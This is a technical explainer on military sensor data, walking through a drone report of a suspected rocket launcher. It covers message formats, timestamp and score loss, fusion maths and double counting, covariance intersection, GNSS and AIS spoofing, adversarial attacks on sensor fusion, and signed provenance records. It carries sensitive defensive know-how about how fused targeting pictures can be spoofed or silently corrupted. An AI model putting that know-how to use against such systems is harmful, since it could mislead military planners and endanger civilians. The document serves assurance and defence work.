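### Message formats and shared models

A message format specifies a report's fields, their order and their units, while a data model defines what the fields mean and what kinds of things the system recognises. Two programs can share a format but use "time" differently, one for when the camera recorded the vehicle and the other for when the drone sent the message.

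NATO publishes many of its formats as standardisation agreements, or STANAGs. STANAG 4609 covers video and the metadata inside it (such as the camera's position), STANAG 4607 covers radar reports of moving vehicles, and STANAG 4676 covers tracks. The drone's video and the radar's report could each follow a NATO standard and still need conversion before anyone could compare them. Video metadata usually count time in microseconds from the start of 1970, whereas the radar format counts milliseconds from midnight on a date given in a separate part of the file. If a converter drops that part, the radar reports lose their date and keep only the time of day.

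SAPIENT is a British standard for networks of sensors. The Ministry of Defence has adopted it for defence against drones, and NATO plans to base a recommended standard on it, according to the government's guidance page *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*. Each sensor processes its own data and sends short messages, such as a track or a classification, to a fusion node that combines them. The specification, which the British Standards Institution publishes free as BSI Flex 335, defines what the parts exchange but leaves their internal workings to manufacturers, so buyers can mix suppliers. The sensors may also choose where to look or when to zoom in, as sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026) explains.

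Short messages save bandwidth but leave out evidence. If the drone labels drainpipes "launcher, 0.87" and sends no picture, nobody at headquarters can see the mistake. A good compromise would be for the drone to keep the image and send it on request, or whenever a planner is about to rely on the label for a serious decision.

Britain's defence laboratory also offers free software that checks whether a component's messages comply with SAPIENT. It checks only their form, so a well-formed message with a wrong position would pass.

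Lattice represents every object on the map as an "entity" made up of optional components. Anduril's *Entities overview* tells developers to expect some components to be missing, since a partial report is often better than none. That rule is sensible for a battlefield, but it means that a report without a time or score may pass through without raising an alarm.

### How a report loses its time and score

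Suppose the radio link fails just after 09:14 and recovers at 09:26. The drone's ground station holds the report until then and passes it to a converter, which translates it into headquarters' shared data model. An update to the drone's software has renamed the time field, so the converter no longer recognises it. The shared data model also records confidence only as low, medium or high.

| Field | What the drone sent | What headquarters stored |
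| --- | --- | --- |
| Label | Rocket launcher | Rocket launcher |
| Score | 0.87 | High |
| Position | Outside the compound | Outside the compound |
| Time of observation | 09:14 | Blank |
| Time of record | None | 09:26 |

The map now shows a launcher outside the compound at 09:26. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers 8 kilometres in twelve minutes, so the real launcher could be well down the convoy's road by then. The radar's sighting was two minutes before the drone's but now appears fourteen minutes older, so the fusion software may fail to join the two reports.

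Real systems fill such gaps in a similar way. According to Anduril, if the sender leaves out the time when it first knew of an object, Lattice enters the time of receipt. That field never changes afterwards, and a separate field holds the time of the latest update from the source. Anyone writing a converter has to know which field records when the camera saw the object.

Converting the score between formats can also introduce errors. Suppose the next program in the chain needs a number and turns "high" into 0.95, while the planners' display marks a vehicle as hostile only above 0.9. The original 0.87 would not have qualified, but the converted score does, without any new evidence. The opposite error can occur when a program reads a missing number as zero. A launcher with a missing score would then fall below the cut-off, and the display would not mark it as hostile.

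CDAO's blueprint requires translation to preserve the quality score and lose no information "in any dimension". A model with three grades of confidence can't meet that requirement on its own, so it is safest to attach the original message to the translated one. A converter should also either reject a report with no time of observation or show it as "time unknown", and should never guess the time.

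A simple test is to convert several thousand recorded messages into the shared model and back again, then list every field that has changed. This would expose both faults in the table but miss errors that cancel out, such as when a converter mistakes local time for universal time in both directions. To catch those, the team needs recordings of flights past known vehicles at known times.

### Working through a broken link

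Edge processing means running software on or near the sensor instead of in a distant data centre, as the drone does when it labels the vehicle on board. Anduril's *Principles* tells developers to assume that the network may be unavailable. In Hellander's account, a node that loses its connection keeps using its last approved model and saves its detections until the link returns. An executive of the software company RTI similarly recommends, in Military Embedded Systems' *Connected combat* (2025), sending data by several paths, storing them when links go down and filling in the gaps afterwards. These are all vendors describing what they sell, but the approach is sound, though incomplete.

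A unit has to choose what to copy locally before it loses contact. The brigade might take the detector, the database entries for its own sector and the list of permissions. These copies may go out of date, so the screen should show when the unit made each one and when somebody last checked the compound.

The software also needs a rule for how long to keep a symbol on the map. Lattice removes an entity after an expiry time set by the program that publishes it. If the expiry time is ten minutes away, the launcher disappears from the map at 09:24, even though it may not have moved. If it is a day away, planners may keep routing convoys around the road until tomorrow, even if the launcher has left. Fading the symbol and showing its age beside it would partly avoid both problems.

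When the link returns, saved reports arrive late and out of order. Lattice accepts an update only if its source time is later than the one already stored, according to the documentation for *lattice-sdk 0.1.2*. This normally stops an old report from overwriting a newer one, but it depends on accurate timestamps. If a converter stamps the 09:14 report with its arrival time of 09:26, that report will replace a correct sighting from 09:20 that came by another route. A sensor whose clock runs half an hour fast does more harm, because the software will ignore every correctly timed update to that entity for the next half hour.

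People may also have changed the same record on both sides of the break. Suppose a patrol drives past the compound at 09:20, sees drainpipes on a flatbed lorry and marks the vehicle "civilian" on its own device. At 09:31 an analyst at headquarters, who can't see the patrol's entry, looks at the drone's report and marks the vehicle "hostile". The link returns at 09:40. Anduril's *Override entity components* states that when two nodes change the same field at the same time, the last writer wins. If the software compares the times of the two entries to apply that rule, the analyst's entry replaces the patrol's. Everybody then sees "hostile", although that entry rests on older and weaker evidence.

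Such a rule is simple, needs no central system to settle conflicts, and makes all the maps match. It is good enough for the colour of a map marker, but not for a label such as "hostile" or "civilian". For those labels, a safer design would keep both entries, show that they conflict and ask a person to settle it. Lattice leaves the sensor's underlying data unchanged, which helps, but it keeps only the most recent record of who changed each field, so an assessor who wants to find the patrol's entry a week later needs a separate log.

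Reports can also be lost. Lattice has a fast publishing method that doesn't confirm to the sender that each message is valid, and any messages still waiting in memory are lost if the connection breaks. The slower method returns errors immediately, and it is fast enough for a drone that sends one detection a minute.

The team can test most of this by cutting the link, entering conflicting changes on both sides, restoring the link and comparing the maps with a written list of what happened. The test should include a break long enough for records to expire, and it should also cover older methods of passing information. Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* recommends that the alliance keep the ability to pass information over rehearsed secondary systems. For the drone report, that could be a voice message giving what the detector reported, where,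 when, and with what score.

### Sharing with allies

Suppose an allied convoy is using the same road. The drone's report may be releasable to the ally while the radar's performance is secret, and the fused track, which draws on both, may take on the radar's classification. CDAO's blueprint includes a service that proposes a higher classification as software combines data. The ally could then receive nothing, even though the drone's report, which matters most to its drivers, was never secret. One remedy is to publish a second track based on the drone alone, but the two headquarters will then have different pictures of the same vehicle, and their staffs need to know that.

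Software can speed up decisions about what to release to foreign partners. Maven has a disclosure feature that tracks the sharing rules, handles requests and automatically sends out releasable products. Its policy library uses a large language model. A wrong release can't be undone, and a wrong refusal could send a partner's convoy past a launcher it wasn't warned about. The two errors need to be measured separately, which a team could do by running the software on past cases that disclosure officers have decided.

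Buying the same product only partly helps allies share data. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in March 2025 and has installed it at its military headquarters in Belgium and a joint command in the Netherlands, according to Janes, which quoted a NATO admiral urging care over how data enter and leave the system. NATO members still have their own sensors, databases and secrecy rules, and each must convert its data before the others can use them.

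Staff who prepare a report for release may also remove details that would reveal the source, such as the drone's identity and flight path. If they remove the time of observation or the score, the ally has the same problem headquarters had at 09:26 and cannot ask the drone unit. The sharing agreement should therefore list the fields that must stay in the report. For the drone's report, these would be the label, the position, the time of observation, the score, and a code number that lets the ally see when two reports come from the same sensor.

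## Fusing sensor reports without false confidence

The code number in the sharing agreement lets an ally's fusion software recognise when two reports came from one camera. Software that misses the connection counts them as two sightings and raises its stated confidence, although nobody has looked at the vehicle again. Combining reports improves an estimate only to the extent that their errors are independent. To fuse the drone's report with the radar's, the software has to align them in time and on one map, correct the sensors' known errors, decide whether both describe the same vehicle, and then combine the positions and identities.

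### Time, place and bias

The radar first picked up the vehicle at 09:12 and the drone photographed it at 09:14. At 40 kilometres an hour, a vehicle covers about 1,300 metres in that time, so the software must predict where the radar's vehicle would be at 09:14 before comparing the two reports. If the radar's speed reading is wrong by 5 kilometres an hour, the prediction is off by about 170 metres. *On BMD Target Tracking* (Serakos, 2014), a US Navy paper on missile defence, makes a similar point about tracks received from another ship. The further ahead the software has to project them, the more detailed its model of the motion may need to be. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the radar followed the vehicle until it parked, seconds before the drone's photograph, so that its last position needs no prediction.

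The two sensors also measure position differently. The radar records a distance and bearing from its mast. The drone records a spot in an image, and its software calculates the ground position from the aircraft's position, its height and the camera's angle. If the drone is a kilometre up with its camera pointing straight down, a one-degree error in that angle shifts the vehicle's position on the map by about 17 metres.

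Averaging reduces random errors but not constant ones, which engineers call biases. If a crew sets up a radar one degree off true north, it misplaces every vehicle at 4 kilometres by 70 metres in the same direction. Averaging a hundred reports might cut a random error of 20 metres to 2, and the software would then report an error of 2 metres for a position that is 70 metres out. The crew can find the bias by aiming the radar at something whose position surveyors have measured. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that software can instead estimate slow biases and clock offsets together with the movement being tracked.

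### Deciding which reports belong together

Suppose the drone's position and the radar's lie 30 metres apart. The drone's error has a standard deviation of 10 metres along each map axis and the radar's has one of 20, so the two positions should typically differ by about 22 metres per axis. A gap of 30 metres is therefore unremarkable.

Software usually makes this judgement with a chi-squared test, which squares the gap, divides it by the sum of the squared errors and compares the result with a threshold. Here the result is 900 divided by 500, or 1.8. For a two-dimensional position the usual threshold is 5.99, which true pairs exceed only 5 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a gap of about 55 metres, and engineers call the area within that distance a gate. The threshold rises with the number of quantities the sensor measures. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks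 in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) simulates a drone that uses 7.81 for a laser scanner measuring three quantities and 12.59 for a satellite receiver measuring six. The drone runs at ten steps a second, so a 5 per cent test would raise a false alarm on each sensor about every two seconds. A practical system should therefore wait for several failures in a row.

A gate can't separate vehicles that stand close together. If two lorries are parked 40 metres apart outside the compound, a radar report of either one may fall inside the gate around the drone's report. Bias causes the opposite mistake. The badly mounted radar's 70-metre shift will usually put its report of the same vehicle outside the gate, so the map shows two. Gammelli and colleagues call this matching step the most fragile part of many systems that build maps from sensor data, because a wrong match adds a large, systematic error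 to everything that follows.

Software can also avoid settling on a pairing too early. Gaglione, Braca and Soldi's 2021 paper from a NATO research centre, *Fusion of Sensor Measurements and Target-Provided Information in Multitarget Tracking*, uses the gate only to discard impossible pairings, then weighs the rest by probability, including pairings with identities that the targets transmit themselves. With the two lorries, this would keep both possibilities open until another report settled the matter. The drone team's assurance case allows one wrong merger in 50, and supporting that with 95 per cent confidence takes about 150 mergers of known vehicles without a mistake.

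### Combining two positions

If the drone's and the radar's errors are independent, the best combination weighs each report by the inverse of its squared error. The error σ of the result follows from the errors of the two reports:

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

With errors of 10 and 20 metres, the right-hand side is 1/100 + 1/400 = 1/80, so σ is √80, or about 8.9 metres. The drone's position gets 80 per cent of the weight and the radar's 20 per cent, which puts the combined position 6 metres from the drone's along the 30-metre line to the radar's. Most tracking software repeats this calculation with every new report, using a procedure called a Kalman filter. The filter predicts the next position from the last known motion, then corrects the prediction with the report, weighting each according to its stated error.

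The formula is reliable only if the error estimates that go into it are accurate. *NavEYE* (2026), which describes a system for ships, points out that a radar's position error grows with distance, yet many fusion methods give the radar a fixed weight. Suppose the radar's error is 20 metres at 4 kilometres and 40 metres at 8 kilometres. Software that still assumes 20 metres at the longer distance will report an error of 8.9 metres for the combined position, when the real error is about 11.3 metres, which is larger than the drone's error alone.

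### One report counted twice

Suppose the drone unit also sends its report to division over a second network. Division's software gives the report a new message number and passes it back to the brigade, where the fusion software counts it as a new sighting. The brigade's track already has a squared error of 80, and the returned report has 100. The formula adds 1/80 and 1/100 to get 1/44.4, so the stated error falls to 6.7 metres.

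The position estimate has become slightly worse, because one photograph now carries 89 per cent of the weight instead of 80, and the real error is about 9.2 metres. If a faulty relay makes the software count the photograph ten times, the stated error drops to 3.1 metres while the real one rises to 9.8. New sightings then correct the track too little. A fresh sighting from a second, equally good drone should get about half the weight, but the formula would give it 9 per cent. If the launcher has started to move, the symbol on the map will lag behind it.

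Specialists call this double counting "data incest", according to *Radar networks* (2020), a review. Copied reports are the most obvious cause. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists subtler causes among drones that exchange tracks, such as starting from the same earlier estimate, watching the same scene or using the same model of how vessels move. The drone and the radar may also share an error if both use satellite navigation to find their own positions.

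One remedy is to trace where each report came from. The review describes an information graph, which finds the common ancestors of two tracks so that the software can remove the information they share, but this works only if every relay preserves the lineage records. Another is to send all the original measurements to one place and fuse them there. Gaglione and colleagues expect this to perform better than fusing finished tracks. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, write that central fusion permits the best possible estimate but makes the centre a single point of failure. This is a poor fit for a brigade that expects to lose its links.

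### Covariance intersection

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann proposed a rule in 1997 for combining estimates when nobody knows how far their errors are related. They called it covariance intersection. It changes the earlier formula by adding a weight ω between 0 and 1:

1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

The software chooses the ω that gives the smallest error. Because the two weights add up to one, the formula averages the information in the two reports instead of adding it together. For the brigade's track and the returned drone report, the right-hand side lies between 1/100 and 1/80. The best choice is ω = 1, which leaves the track unchanged, with an error of 8.9 metres, however many times the drone report comes back.

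Forsling and colleagues call an estimate conservative if its stated error is never smaller than its real one. Covariance intersection produces a conservative fused estimate however the errors in the original estimates are related, provided each of those estimates was conservative. If the drone's error is really 30 metres and its software states 10, the rule carries that mistake into the fused estimate.

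| Reports combined | Independent formula, stated error | Independent formula, real error | Covariance intersection, stated and real error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone and radar | 8.9 m | 8.9 m | 10 m |
| Their fused track and the returned drone report | 6.7 m | 9.2 m | 8.9 m |

The first row shows the accuracy lost when the drone and the radar are independent. Covariance intersection keeps the drone's 10-metre error and discards the radar's contribution. Fusing ten independent sensors, each with a 10-metre error, would reduce the error to 3.2 metres under the ordinary formula but leave it at 10 metres under covariance intersection. *State Estimation* (2026) explains that the rule treats all its sources as totally correlated, so it cannot use any independent information they hold.

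The loss is smaller when the reports are least precise in different directions. A drone that views the compound at a shallow angle from the south might have an error of 10 metres east to west and 40 metres north to south, and a drone viewing it from the east might have the reverse. The independent formula gives a combined error of 9.7 metres on both axes. Covariance intersection gives 13.7 metres, far below the 40-metre error each drone has on its weaker axis.

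No better rule would recover the difference without extra knowledge. Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that covariance intersection gives the tightest safe bound for two estimates whose relation is completely unknown, though not necessarily for three or more. In *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, Ajgl and Straka (2024) regard that case as mature, and cases where the relation is partly known as still open research. The drone team can use the ordinary formula for the drone and the radar, as long as their reports arrive directly and the team has shown that their errors are unrelated, and covariance intersection for anything that comes from another headquarters.

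### Identity by Bayes' rule

A position error of a few metres rarely changes a convoy's route, but a wrong identification can. Software that combines identity reports using Bayes' rule starts with the odds that a vehicle on a given road is a launcher. It then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the detector is to label a launcher "launcher" than to give anything else that label.

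Suppose one vehicle in ten on the road is a launcher, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9. In the test described earlier, the detector correctly labelled 90 per cent of launchers and mislabelled about 3.3 per cent of other vehicles as launchers, a ratio of 27. Near a building site full of pipe lorries, it might mislabel 10 per cent of other vehicles, which lowers the ratio to 9. One launcher report then turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds, or a 50 per cent probability. The radar doesn't change these odds, because it picks up a vehicle-sized object whether that object is a launcher or a lorry.

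If the same report comes back over the second network and the software counts it again, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. A third count gives 81 to 1, or 98.8 per cent. A display that marks vehicles as hostile above 90 per cent would then turn the symbol red, based on one photograph that is as likely to show drainpipes as a launcher.

This error can also occur within a single network. A video camera takes perhaps 30 pictures a second, and three in a row show the same load from the same angle. Software that multiplies the odds by the ratio for each picture goes from 10 to 98.8 per cent in a tenth of a second. Separate evidence has to be able to fail in a different way, such as a view from the side, a heat image or a report from a patrol driving past. Where the origin of two identity estimates is unclear, the software can take the weighted geometric mean of their odds, a rule similar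 to covariance intersection, so that two copies of a 50 per cent estimate still give 50 per cent.

### When several sensors receive the same lie

Jamming drowns satellite navigation signals in noise, and the receiver usually shows that it has lost them. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, so the receiver keeps working but computes a false position. Even with a perfect camera and detector, a spoofed drone can place the launcher outside the wrong compound. Ships can spread the same error through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts a ship's name, course and satellite position. Kassas's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* describes how these false positions reach nearby vessels and shore authorities and can fill a map with "ghost ships". A fusion system that uses AIS data receives the false positions too.

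Consistency tests flag reports that cannot be true. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) applied such tests to AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The software flagged any ship that appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or strayed more than 5 kilometres from its predicted path, and it confirmed an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the reports in half an hour were implausible. It then searched for places where many ships had implausible reports at the same time, since a broken transponder affects only one ship. It found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the software detected spoofing in January 2025 at the spot where the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground that May, after another spoofing incident.

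Those thresholds suit ships but would be far too loose for a compound. The researchers chose 5 kilometres because ordinary faults can shift a position by hundreds of metres, but a shift of 300 metres is enough to put the drone's launcher outside a relief agency's gate. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) used a similar two-stage method and found that gaps in the data and ships that seem to jump back to port sometimes passed the tests in busy waters. It concludes that AIS alone can't definitively show who or what caused a disturbance. The cause isn't always an enemy. Off California in January 2026, ships' tracks jumped and showed speeds above 100 knots, and *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) gives a GPS test as the likely cause.

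Comparing sensors with each other fails when they are all wrong by the same amount. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (Park and Yoo, 2026) simulated a group of drones that check their satellite positions against the measured distances between them. When a false signal shifted every drone's position equally, the distances still matched. One such check flagged the shift only 1.7 per cent of the time, below its 5 per cent false-alarm rate and so no better than chance. Similarly, if a spoofer shifts the satellite positions of both the drone and the radar 300 metres east, their reports of the launcher agree, pass the gate and fuse into a position with a stated uncertainty of 8.9 metres.

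Detecting such a shift requires a reference that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a fixed radio beacon or a road junction in the drone's picture that software can match to a map. Park and Yoo show in simulation that a few drones with such a reference can restore the true positions of the rest. The reference must also fail independently. If it drifts, a slow shift can be mistaken for that drift.

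### Two experiments with hostile sensors

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) uses recordings that an uncrewed vessel made off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. Separate models read the radar screen, the AIS display and the camera picture. Software then checked whether several sensors showed the same contact, whether the positions matched, and whether the ship's size in the AIS message fitted the radar return. Each check raised or lowered the contact's confidence score by a fixed amount.

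The researchers attacked the system with false AIS and radar signals and doctored images, and compared it with single-sensor models. They measured loss, the gap between the stated confidence and the truth. In the best cases, the checks reduced loss by 100 per cent for spoofing and by 35 per cent for multi-pronged attacks on the images. Without the checks, basic fusion was still vulnerable to a coordinated deception in which false AIS messages reported an oil tanker where there was a real buoy, so the radar and camera also detected something. The size check is meant to catch this, since a buoy returns a much smaller radar echo than an oil tanker.

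The system's score is useful as a warning but shouldn't pass for a probability, because its developers choose how much each check is worth.

Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, present software that learns which sensors to trust. They simulated city junctions with four sensor platforms, some on vehicles and some at the roadside, and corrupted the data from one or two of them. The software estimates what each platform should be able to see, so a platform doesn't lose trust for missing a car hidden behind a lorry. A platform gains trust when others confirm the objects it reports, and loses trust more quickly when they contradict it. The software then gives less weight to reports from distrusted platforms.

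When one platform invented objects, the method removed 94 per cent of the error that the attack had added to the shared picture. When two of the four did so, the error score of those two rose from about 1.2 to over 7, but the trust estimates brought the error in the shared picture back to near its normal level, an average reduction of 76 per cent. When one platform hid two objects instead, the shared picture barely changed because the others still saw them, and the software soon marked that platform as untrustworthy.

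All three cases were staged in a simulator, and Hallyburton and Pajic name conditions in which they expect the method to fail. Attackers who coordinate can confirm each other's false reports, and where few sensors overlap, there is no other sensor to contradict a false report. Sparse overlap is common near a front line, where the drone may be the only sensor with a view of the compound. Double counting would also do damage here, because a drone report that returns under a new sender's name looks like confirmation from a second sensor.

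### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor should ask for the stated errors to be tested against vehicles of known position. The team drives a vehicle carrying a surveying receiver past the sensors and records the track. For each pass, it squares the difference between the track and the true position along one axis, then divides the result by the square of the stated error. Gammelli and colleagues describe this as a standard check. If the stated errors are right, the results average about 1. For the double-counted track, which has a stated error of 6.7 metres and a real error of 9.2 metres, they average about 1.9.

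Fifty separate passes are enough for a useful trial. A well-calibrated system's average over 50 passes would fall between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95 out of 100 such trials, while the double-counted track would exceed that range about nine times in ten. Five hundred reports of one parked lorry don't count as 500 separate passes, because they share the same bias. The team should also vary the distance, since a radar with a fixed stated error could pass at 4 kilometres and fail at 8.

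Testers can use the same vehicles to check whether the fused launcher probabilities match how often the vehicles are launchers, as described earlier for the detector's own scores.

Some faults appear only if somebody provokes them, so the assessor should also ask for these trials, using the figures from the example:

- Send the drone's report again over a second network under a new message number. The stated error should stay at 8.9 metres and the launcher probability at 50 per cent.
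- Run a pass without the radar. The stated error should be 10 metres. Then drop the radar halfway through another pass and watch the symbol, because *NavEYE* warns that switching from a fused track to a single source can make position and speed jump.
- Park two lorries 40 metres apart. The map should show two vehicles or mark the match as uncertain.
- Shift the recorded positions of the drone and the radar by the same 300 metres. If no alarm follows, the assurance case has to list common spoofing as something the system can't detect.

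In the field, nobody knows the true position of an enemy launcher, but the software can compare each new report with the position it predicted and check that the differences are as large as the stated errors imply. This check runs continuously and catches a radar knocked out of alignment. It would miss the shared 300-metre shift if the shift grew slowly enough, because every new report would be close to the predicted position.

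## Recording where data came from and what was done to them

When the drone's report arrives again over a second network, the fusion software can discard it only if the message contains information showing that both copies came from the same photograph. That information is part of the report's provenance. The report's lineage, the record of what people and software did to it afterwards, lets an assessor trace the red symbol on the planners' map back to the camera. Both records must stay with the report through every conversion, and readers must be able to tell whether anyone has altered them.

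### What the record holds

The drone can record the provenance itself at 09:14. The record needs the camera's ID number, the time of observation, the position and how the software calculated it, the operator on duty, and the version of the detector that produced the label and score. It should also identify the original photograph, which may stay on board. If the team later finds a fault in version 2.1 of the detector, it can use the version number to find which of last month's labels to check again.

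The lineage grows with every later step. For that morning it might look like this:

| Time | Person or software | What they did | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 09:14 | Detector 2.1, on the drone | Labelled the vehicle "launcher", 0.87 | One photograph |
| 09:20 | Patrol leader | Marked the vehicle "civilian" | Saw drainpipes on a flatbed lorry |
| 09:26 | Converter 5.3 | Dropped the time of observation and turned 0.87 into "high" | The drone's report |
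| 09:27 | Fusion software | Joined the report to the radar's track | The converted report and the radar's reports |
| 09:31 | Analyst at headquarters | Marked the vehicle "hostile" | The drone's report |

The "Basis" column shows that the analyst's mark adds no evidence to the original 0.87. Without that column, the patrol's mark and the analyst's would look like conflicting opinions of equal weight, and the analyst's is more recent.

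### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a record so that any change to the record almost certainly changes the code. A toy version starts with 7 and, for each digit of the record, multiplies the running total by 31, adds the digit and keeps the last three figures. A record with the time 0914 and the score 87 gives 346. Changing the time to 0926 changes the code to 059.

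The toy hash has only a thousand possible codes, so a forger could soon find a false record that also gives 346. SHA-256, a widely used hash, has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and there is no known practical way to make a second record with the same code as the first.

A hash alone detects accidental changes better than deliberate ones, because anyone who alters the record can also compute a new hash. A digital signature makes deliberate changes detectable too. The drone holds a private key, a very large secret number, which its software combines with the hash to produce the signature. Headquarters holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. A certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to that drone.

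One record can then go through the check as follows:

1. At 09:14 the drone computes the hash, 346, signs it and saves the record with the signature.
2. At 09:26 the ground station's software replaces the time of observation with the time of arrival.
3. Headquarters computes the hash of the record it received and gets 059. The signature fits only 346, so the check fails.

The failure shows that the record differs from the one the drone signed, but not which field changed, who changed it or whether they meant to. Headquarters needs a copy of the original to find out.

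Legitimate conversions also invalidate the signature, because the converter has to rewrite the report in headquarters' format. Besides attaching the signed original, the converter should include the original's hash in its own version and sign that version with its own key. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, likewise recommends that whoever changes training data sign the new version. A faulty converter can still get the time wrong and sign the result. Both signatures would then be valid, and only comparing the two records would reveal the mistake.

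NSA advises developers to stop a training run and audit the whole database if it fails its certificate check. A planner with a convoy on the road shouldn't be so strict, because one corrupted byte could then hide a warning about a launcher. The map could instead show the launcher's symbol with a mark that the report has changed since the drone signed it.

### A log that resists quiet edits

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. In the usual design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose that after a mistaken strike somebody rewrites the analyst's 09:31 entry from "hostile" to "unknown". The next entry still contains the hash of the original wording, which no longer matches the rewritten entry.

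A person who controls the entire log could hide the edit by recomputing every later hash. NSA wants a signed ledger that no single party can manipulate without detection, so somebody else must hold part of the evidence. The brigade could send division the newest hash every hour. Each hash is only 32 bytes and commits the brigade to everything in the log up to that point.

The log also keeps the patrol's entry, which arrives when the link returns at 09:40, even if the map shows only the analyst's.

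A permanent log has drawbacks. NSA accepts that owners may need to delete old material, and an analyst may paste something secret into a log that many people can read. A sensible design keeps the reports in ordinary storage and puts only their hashes in the log. An owner can then delete a report, and the log will still show that it existed and when.

### NATO's labels

A report that crosses between headquarters also needs to include the rules on who may read it. NATO's STANAG 4774 sets the format for a confidentiality label, which lists the security policy it follows, the classification, any further conditions, and the dates of creation and review. Isode (2026), which makes military messaging software, gives an example label that marks a message as secret and releasable to Australia.

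STANAG 4778 covers binding, which means attaching a label to data. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) is meant to give allies a consistent way to describe bindings of various types and strengths. A weak binding might only put the label beside the data in the same message. The strongest signs the label and data together. According to Isode, that signature confirms that the label is valid, that it belongs to this data and that nobody has modified the data since. It can usually also identify the signer.

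A confidentiality label does not identify the camera or the detector, so the team would have to put the drone report's provenance fields in the data itself or in additional metadata covered by the same signature. A third standard, STANAG 5636, supplies common descriptive fields, mainly to help people find data with search tools. NATO intends it to work with the other two.

Borders between networks are a weak point. Isode describes gateways that convert a label from one country's security policy to another's. This changes the signed content, so the gateway has to sign the result, and the receiver then depends on the gateway as well as on the drone. Isode tested its products in a multinational trial in June 2025, but in March 2026 it still listed label support as a planned feature for most of them.

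### When the record is missing

Signatures can show that a record was changed but not that one was removed. If a converter passes on only the word "launcher", the result looks just like a message from an old radar that never kept records.

Broadcasters have a similar problem with video. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media using Open Standards-based Metadata* (2024) argues that signed metadata in the file and a watermark in the picture depend on each other, and that reasonable assurance requires both. A watermark is a faint pattern in the image that software can detect, and it may carry a number that leads back to the lost record. This could work for the drone's video, but the short text report has no picture to hold a watermark.

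For text, headquarters can keep a list of the sources that always sign their messages. An unsigned message in the drone's name is then suspicious, but one from the old radar is normal, though it deserves less weight. Some software is also designed to fill in missing metadata, and NSA suggests doing this for training sets with reference data and trusted outside data. This is reasonable for photographs if the record marks each filled-in value as an estimate. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a guess about the month of a photograph from a date the camera recorded.

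### Weak radios

Records take up room on the radio link. Suppose the drone's report is 200 bytes long and the link carries 9,600 bits a second, so that the report alone takes about a sixth of a second. The additions compare as follows:

| Addition | Size | Extra time on the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common elliptic-curve signature | 64 bytes | 0.05 seconds |
| Label like Isode's sample, as plain text | About 500 bytes | 0.4 seconds |
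| ML-DSA signature at its highest security level | 4,627 bytes | 3.9 seconds |

ML-DSA is a US standard for digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers, which could one day forge the signatures in common use. Each ML-DSA signature takes up a few kilobytes. That hardly matters for the datasets that developers use to train and adjust models, for which NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures. But the signatures are too large for a drone sending one report a second over this link to sign each one with ML-DSA.

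The drone could sign its reports in groups of 60, which cuts the signature data to about 77 bytes per report. Planners would then wait up to a minute for the signature, and losing one report would make the other 59 impossible to verify unless the drone also sent a list of the reports' hashes. The drone could instead add to each report a 16-byte code made with a key it shares with the ground station. The code protects the report over the radio, but it can't prove to anyone else which of the two devices wrote the report, since both hold the key. The ground station would add the full signature before passing the report on.

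The shared key is probably the better choice for this drone. Headquarters has to trust the ground station a little more, but the report arrives in time to be useful. The labels can also be smaller, because STANAG 4774 allows compact binary encodings in place of text.

The drone could also keep the full record on board and send only its hash, but if the enemy shoots the drone down, headquarters will have no record to check against the hash.

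### Secret sources

A good provenance record contains details that staff remove before they release a report to an ally, such as the drone's identity and flight path. NSA's general rule is that the output of an AI system should have the same classification as its input, so one secret field could keep the whole report from being released.

STANAG 4778 allows separate labels for separate parts of a report, so the position and time can go to the ally without the flight path. Removing the flight path would invalidate an ordinary signature over the whole report. The drone can avoid this by hashing each field separately and signing the list of hashes. The ally receives the releasable fields and only the hashes of the rest, and can still check the signature.

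If the drone's identity is one of 500 known numbers, anyone can hash all 500 and see which one matches. The software therefore has to mix a long random number into each field before it computes the hash.

The ally then knows that the withheld fields exist and that nobody has altered them since, but can't judge whether the source is reliable. A record can be valid even if its source is an informant who has been wrong four times out of five. The originator can add a rating of the source's reliability, but the ally has to take that rating on trust.

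### Records for training data and models

The version number in the drone's record identifies the detector, whose history also matters. Developers describe that history in three kinds of document.

A data card records who collected a dataset, where, when and with what camera, who marked the objects, and what is missing. NSA uses the related term "data statement" and says it helps people understand how experimental results might generalise. The drone's data card might list 12,000 photographs from two desert ranges, all taken from June to August, with no lorries carrying pipes. A buyer who read that would know to ask for a winter test.

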